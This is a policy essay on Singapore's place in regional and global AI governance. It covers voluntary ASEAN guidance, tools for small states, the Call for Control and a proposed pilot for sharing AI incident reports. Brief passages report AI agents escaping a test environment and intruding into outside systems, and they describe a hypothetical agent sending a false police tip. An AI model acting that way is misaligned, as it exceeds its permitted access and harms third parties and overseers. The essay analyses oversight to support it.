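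The network has been slow to start. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2025), looked forward to its formal establishment by early 2026. In a May 2026 presentation, Superamanian (2026) still said it "will be established in 2026". Until the network has money and staff, the working group that Singapore chairs remains the more established body.

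### Small states beyond the region

Beyond ASEAN, Singapore's audience is the Forum of Small States, which it helped to found at the United Nations in New York in 1992. The forum meets several times a year and has added chapters in Geneva, Vienna and London. In October 2022 it gained a digital branch, Digital FOSS, where officials in charge of digital policy share their experiences.

The branch has given small states some access to larger discussions. PR Newswire's *Singapore Prepares Ahead to Leverage Artificial Intelligence for a Better Future* reports that Singapore arranged for Digital FOSS fellows to tell members of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI about the difficulties small states face, when the body held its final meeting in Singapore in May 2024. A country with only a few AI specialists would struggle to get such a hearing by itself.

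The AI Playbook for Small States followed that September. Singapore and Rwanda compiled it, and Josephine Teo announced it at the UN Summit of the Future in New York, allAfrica reported. Singapore had asked all members of Digital FOSS what they needed. Many were short of money, data and trained people, and their markets were too small to give them much say in how AI develops. IMDA thanks 24 countries, including Bhutan, Fiji, Estonia and Zambia, for feedback and contributions. Counting the two compilers, 26 of the forum's 108 members were involved. The compilers call Singapore "the convenor" in their preface.

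The playbook is mostly a collection of examples that an official could copy. Rwanda, which has about one doctor for every 10,000 patients, uses chatbots to guide call-centre nurses through questions that identify the most urgent cases. New Zealand's privacy commissioner explained how the existing privacy law applies to each stage of building and using an AI system, so companies had guidance without waiting for a new law. For safety, the playbook recommends starting with existing laws, such as those on personal data, and using free testing tools like AI Verify and Moonshot. This is sensible advice for a ministry with few staff, but it is about using AI well and gives a small state no new influence over the companies that build frontier models.

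In September 2025 Teo launched the Singapore Digital Gateway, a website that offers foreign officials more than 30 free resources. They include the playbook, Singapore's AI strategy, its testing tools and the design of its digital identity system. Singapore also planned training with the World Bank and the UN Development Programme, according to the digital ministry's *Singapore Launches Digital Platform to Share Resources with Countries for Inclusive Development* (2025). The announcement sets no target for the number of users or countries, and the number of resources doesn't measure how much they are used.

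In a comment printed in the playbook, Slovakia's digital ministry said that building consensus on AI rules makes small states more visible and gives their businesses wider "interoperable markets". Singapore benefits in the same way when other governments adopt its tools. But the tools are free and open-source, and many of the forum's members are too small or poor to be important customers, so commercial gain alone does not explain Singapore's effort well.

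### Is voluntary guidance enough?

The main objection to the ASEAN guide is that it is voluntary. A government can endorse the principles and do nothing, and a company can adopt only the parts that cost little. Critics can also point to the guide's support from business. ASEAN (2024) called it "business-friendly" in a bulletin for companies. *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, a review by the US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies in the region, praised it as "pragmatic as opposed to fear-based" and contrasted it with the European Union's binding AI Act. Business approval does not prove that the guide is weak, since clear advice also helps careful companies. But the guide lets companies assess their own risks, so it does little to restrain careless ones.

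Defenders reply that countries so different could not have agreed on anything stricter. ASEAN works by consensus, and its members range from Singapore to countries with very few people who could inspect an AI system. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, writing in The National Law Review, called guidance instead of regulation a "healthy balance" for such a varied region. A government without specialists probably could not have enforced a regional version of the European law, and an unenforced law might have been worse than openly voluntary guidance.

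This is a good argument against a strict regional law in 2024, but it does not explain why ASEAN settled for so little. Members could have promised to publish each year which recommendations they had carried out, which would have taken little work and forced no one to regulate. The voluntary approach also suited Singapore, whose own framework is voluntary, and matched Wong's 2023 view that strict rules would be premature.

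ASEAN can also negotiate formal agreements when its members want them. In June 2026, members expected to sign a digital pact that November, once lawyers had checked the text, according to The Star's *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026). Trade rules are easier to agree on because each member can see what it gains, but the pact still weakens the argument that differences in capacity rule out any commitments.

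There is little evidence that companies have adopted the guide. Its six case studies describe what organisations were already doing. For example, Gojek, an Indonesian ride-hailing and payments company, tested its models against fixed benchmarks before release, and UCARE.AI kept refining a system that predicts hospital bills. The case studies show that the advice is practical, but not that the guide changed anyone's behaviour. Two of the four case studies in the supplement are about training models in Thai and Vietnamese, which is valuable but has little to do with safety.

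Vietnam has since passed a binding AI law, so the voluntary guide did not stop a member from going further. This answers the fear that non-binding regional rules would hold every member to the same low standard. It also weakens the claim that the region was not ready for law, because at least one member evidently thought it was.

The drawback is that the rules are drifting apart, which the guide was meant to prevent. Singapore's own AI frameworks for companies are still voluntary, according to Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), so a company operating in both Singapore and Vietnam has legal duties in Vietnam but mostly advice in Singapore. Kristina Fong, an economist at a Singapore research institute, had argued that the guide should be a basis for closer regional engagement (Fong (2024)), which is now more urgent. Teo said in June 2026 that Singapore would use its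 coming chairmanship of ASEAN to align the members' approaches to AI governance. Singapore could start by mapping the guide onto Vietnam's law, requirement by requirement, as it did with the American framework. Companies would then know which of their existing checks also meet a legal duty, and members still writing their laws would have a common text to start from.

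## Singapore and the oversight of frontier AI in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents got into computer systems without authorisation. One OpenAI agent broke out of a controlled test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Another got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal, according to Lee's *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). Until then, Singapore's safety work had produced tests, research priorities and voluntary advice. That autumn, its leaders joined a wider effort to put outside checks on the companies that build frontier models.

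### The Call for Control

On 21 September, during the annual meeting of the UN General Assembly in New York, Wong signed the Call for Control, an appeal led by Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the first signatories as the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

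The Call makes three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional organisations should develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure countries in every region can get expert help and trusted evaluations. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible, and bring states together when a model crosses an agreed threshold of dangerous capability.

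The second demand is closest to what Singapore already does through its joint tests and its tools for small states. The third is the most ambitious, but it would only have states explore the idea. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, described the Call as seeking binding government oversight, which goes further than the Call's text. The signatories took on no legal duties and set no deadlines.

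Wong wrote on social media the next day that "AI holds tremendous promise, but it must always remain under human control and oversight". He added that Singapore wanted to use AI to benefit its people, but that safeguards had to be in place as the technology grew more powerful (AsiaOne, *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control*, 2026).

The Call stayed open for other leaders to sign, and by late October AsiaOne reported that 22 countries had signed, including Singapore. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the frontier models, have not joined, so the signatories have little direct power over the developers they are addressing. The European Union is a partial exception because it can set conditions for any company that wants to sell there.

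### Does mandatory testing conflict with Wong's 2023 view?

The Call is compatible with Wong's objection in 2023 to licensing AI systems only on proof that they were harmless. It does not ask for such proof, and a developer could test a model, let outsiders examine it, report the flaws found and still release it. The Call also covers only frontier models, while Wong's remark was about AI in general.

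They could still conflict later, because the Call leaves open who would enforce the testing and what should happen when a model does badly. Wong's signature does not commit him to letting a regulator block the release of a model that fails. If a regulator could do so, mandatory testing would be a kind of licensing, though with a lower bar than harmlessness.

Wong's emphasis has changed, however. In 2023 he mainly warned against regulating too strictly. By May 2026 he was giving equal weight to the danger that governments could act too slowly and leave citizens exposed to harm (VietnamPlus' *Singaporean PM calls for balance between AI safety, innovation*). He went further on 12 October, in a public conversation with the head of DBS, a Singaporean bank. According to AsiaOne's *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption* (2026), he said a binding global framework might be realistic only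 over time, but he wanted independent governing boards and mandatory audits for frontier developers right away.

*PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies* (Zaidi, 2026) described the same conversation differently, as a call for a global watchdog that could audit AI systems and gradually tighten the requirements. A board inside each company would be much weaker than a watchdog over all of them. Both reports mention audits, so Wong evidently now supports some outside checks on frontier developers, but it is less clear who he thinks should carry them out. The incidents of that summer probably explain much of the shift.

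Singapore does not yet hold companies at home to the same standard. Much of its system for checking AI is not legally binding, although the Tech for Good Institute's *Assurance as Infrastructure* suggests that buyers and insurers may come to require compliance with the voluntary guidance. According to *Facilitating the Safe Adoption of AI*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann, the government promised in 2026 to "progressively strengthen safeguards" for high-risk systems such as frontier models. Demanding mandatory testing carries some risk for Singapore, because it is courting OpenAI and Google, which would have to do the testing. A critic could still say the demand is easy to make, since Singapore has no frontier developer of its own to burden.

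### The complaint that the Call is not practical

Three days after the Call came out, Aguirre welcomed the leaders' concern in *Statement* (2026) but wrote that the urgency "requires practical solutions". Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. He wants every country to license AI companies and make them guarantee that a system is controllable and safe before they develop it and again before they release it. He also wants companies to be liable for harm, and executives to be criminally liable in serious cases. He calls for a halt to the most dangerous work, above all on AI that improves itself, and wants countries to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets.

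The Call has no penalties, which supports his complaint. A country can also pass his proposals into law without waiting for Washington or Beijing, but they suit the European Union better than Singapore. A frontier developer could leave a market of six million people with little loss, and Singapore would then be without the technology. His licence is very close to the one Wong rejected in 2023, since a guarantee of safety is about as hard to give as proof of harmlessness.

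Liability is a more realistic option for a small state. Singapore's courts could award damages for harm done in the country, and clear rules on who pays would give companies some reason to be careful. Wong left that question open at the law forum in May.

### Balakrishnan's idea of a framework convention

On 26 September Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, told the General Assembly that states should explore all options, including "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a treaty that sets principles and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements, as the UN climate convention of 1992 did. Garekar reported that Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework in his speech to the assembly.

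Balakrishnan named three risks: people could lose control of autonomous systems, rogue actors could use AI to make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and AI could severely disrupt politics, economies and societies. He argued that because these risks cross borders, countries need rules that everyone understands in the same way, as drivers in New York, Beijing, Moscow and Singapore all understand traffic lights. He wanted developers to test models rigorously before release, and he wanted clear limits on what autonomous systems may do. He also said every state, including those without advanced models or much money, should have a meaningful stake in the arrangement.

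Wong suggested that a new institution might be needed to set common technical standards for AI, and gave the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as examples. The ITU manages standards for the world's telephone and digital networks. The IAEA oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology, partly by sending inspectors to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons.

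An AI body like the ITU could get countries to agree on how to test a model and report the results. States would have good reason to cooperate, because common tests save everyone work. An AI body like the IAEA would have to check what developers are doing, which is much harder because a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, whereas inspectors can weigh uranium. Inspectors would have a better chance with the large data centres that developers need for training, if host countries agreed to let them in. Balakrishnan spoke mainly of technical standards, so the ITU is the closer model for what he proposed.

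He also said it was "too late to call for a halt", because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money companies with frontier models stand to make. The day before, at the Asia Society in New York, he had said that China in particular would not stop because it had missed the industrial revolution, had suffered a century of humiliation as a result, and had "absolutely no intention of missing it again".

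This is an argument that a halt won't happen, and it leaves open whether one would be a good idea. It is fairly convincing about a general halt but less so about a narrow one, such as Aguirre's proposal on AI that improves itself, since rivals have sometimes agreed to give up particular weapons while still competing in everything else. The incentives Balakrishnan described are also a problem for his own plan, because a company racing a competitor has the same reason to resist slow, rigorous tests as to resist a halt. He answered that rules would give people the confidence to use AI, just as good brakes let a driver go faster. That is true for a bank choosing a supplier, but it may not be for a developer a few weeks ahead of its rival.

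Time is another difficulty. The climate convention did not produce binding emissions targets until the Kyoto Protocol five years later, which the United States never ratified. Frontier models change a great deal in five months. Starting a framework convention early might still be worthwhile, because it would give states a permanent place to negotiate and might attract governments that would refuse specific duties. But it could not be the main protection against the models of the next few years. Balakrishnan raised it as an option but submitted no treaty text, and it was still only an idea in December 2026.

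### Wong's incident-reporting pilot

Singapore's most practical proposal, on incident reporting, came a month later. The subject was already under discussion there. Josephine Teo had called for aviation-style safeguards on 17 September, as CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026) reported. On 13 October, at a closed-door meeting during Singapore's annual cybersecurity conference, countries asked Anthropic and OpenAI to report faster and more openly when people use AI in cyberattacks (Ng, 2026, in *Singapore International Cyber Week*).

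On 28 October Norway and Finland held a virtual meeting of leaders from the European Commission and 22 countries. Wong told them that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that build them, although governments and businesses that use the models also run into serious failures. They also see near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but didn't. Existing rules may not require anyone to report these cases, so other users never hear of them.

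Wong proposed that interested countries start with a pilot for sharing AI incident reports. According to AsiaOne, they would first agree on common incident categories. If one country files a chatbot leak under privacy and another files it under cybersecurity, nobody can tell how common such leaks are. The countries would then decide what each report should contain and how to collect and exchange reports securely. They would consider a wider framework only after testing the system and identifying its problems. Participation would be voluntary, and the exchange would respect security and commercial secrets, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

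Wong also suggested that small groups of countries from different regions each lead one piece of work and build on what others have done. This is the "flexible multilateralism" he recommended for trade. It may suit incident reporting better than other parts of AI safety, because a report is useful to the members even if the countries that build the models don't join.

### How far does the comparison with aviation go?

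Wong took his model from international aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Near misses are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes, so studying them gives investigators a chance to fix a problem before it kills anyone.

Aviation has several advantages that Wong's pilot scheme would lack. Investigators have legal powers to collect evidence and can recover the flight recorder. Many countries also protect pilots who report their own mistakes, which makes it easier for them to be honest. A voluntary AI scheme depends on people who may be embarrassed by what happened, and the developer usually keeps the best evidence, the record of what the model did and why. AI users may also fail to notice near misses, which pilots generally recognise.

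AI reports can also be dangerous. A full account of how someone got around a model's safeguards is useful to the next attacker, so participants would have to limit who can read it, and fewer people could then learn from it. These problems are not a reason to reject the pilot, since its purpose is to discover such difficulties on a small scale, but they do suggest that reports from users will not be enough without some help from developers.

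Suppose, for example, that a developer is testing an AI agent with internet access, and the agent sends a police website a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police dismiss it as spam, and the developer finds out only weeks later, while reviewing its records.

This would be a near miss, because a more believable tip could have led detectives to investigate an innocent person. A report under Wong's scheme might classify it as, for example, "unauthorised action on an outside system". It would list the model, its task, its access, what it sent and to whom, how long the error went unnoticed, and what the company changed afterwards. Other developers could then check whether their test systems can reach public websites. Police forces in other countries could look for automated messages in their tip forms, and safety institutes that test agents, including Singapore's, could add a similar scenario.

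But a scheme that relied on users would probably miss such a case. The police would have the message but no obvious way to know that an AI model had written it. Only the developer could link the message to the model, so the developer would have to report it. Users are better placed to report failures in tools they run themselves, such as a hospital's diagnostic system or a ministry's chatbot.

Finland and Norway said after the meeting that experts from interested countries would discuss ways to improve AI safety and security. According to EconoTimes, they gave no timetable and did not say the leaders had accepted Wong's pilot. As far as public reports show, the pilot was still a proposal in early December.

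### The Paris Declaration

Another group took up incident reporting on 9 November, twelve days after Wong's proposal, when nine countries and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The countries included France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. No Chinese company signed, nor did Google or Meta.

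The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers agreed to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut a model down, even during training. The signatories saw value in aligning how they classify incidents and in sharing information on serious cyber incidents, failures of control and other "precursor signals of serious harm", which resemble the near misses Wong described. They agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

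The declaration therefore includes the developers who hold the records, and Wong's pilot needs them most. The pilot would add a definite order of steps for getting started and a role for ordinary users, both of which the declaration lacks. The two efforts would fit together well, and Wong himself had advised countries to build on existing work. If the groups settle on different categories, companies will have to report the same failure twice and the results will be hard to combine.

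Singapore did not sign the declaration in Paris on 9 November, but this is weak evidence about its views. Only five of the 20 countries whose leaders or ministers launched the Call for Control signed, and Germany, Australia and Denmark are also missing. The declaration gives no reason for any country's absence, and Singapore supports most of what is in it. Like the Call, the declaration has no penalties, and its value will depend on whether the signatories publish the findings they promised.

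### Do both sides trust Singapore?

The United States and China each lead an AI group. China invited Singapore to join its proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On 9 September Teo told parliament that the government was considering the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China and others, and that ASEAN had no common position on the Chinese organisation or on Pax Silica, the American-led coalition (CNA's *Josephine Teo on Singapore’s position on global AI cooperation initiatives* (2026)). Singapore took part in Pax Silica's founding summit in Washington in December 2025. Pax Silica is mainly about secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI, so Singapore's participation is little evidence of its views on AI safety, but it puts Singapore closer to the American group than to the Chinese one.

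There is other evidence that Singapore can talk to both sides. Three days after Wong signed the Call, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Teo's ministry, argued for much the same things at a Singapore forum run by Business China, a non-profit that promotes ties between the two countries. He said that countries could regulate AI differently and still agree on how to evaluate models, when to require extra safeguards and how to report incidents, "so that competition does not become recklessness" (Lee). *S'pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI* (Devaraj, 2026) reports that Wong has described Singapore's commercial offer in similar terms, as an open system that AI firms from around the world can plug into.

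A great power gives up very little, however, by issuing an invitation or listening politely. Washington or Beijing would give better evidence of trust by sharing sensitive information with Singapore, or by accepting a limit on its own developers at Singapore's request. There is no public example of either. President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety in his UN speech on 22 September, the day of Wong's post, and rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre noted. Wong had called agreement between the two powers "a tall order" in June, and nothing Singapore did that autumn appears to have made it easier. By signing the Call, Wong took a position that Trump had no sympathy for, but signing with some twenty other governments was much less risky than signing alone.

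The Chinese invitation will be harder to decide on, because Singapore would have to answer it under its own name. Membership could give Singapore a say in China's plans for AI governance, and being in both groups would support its claim not to take sides. Joining could also make American officials and companies more careful about what they share. Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027, and its neighbours are likely to watch what it decides because the members have no common position.
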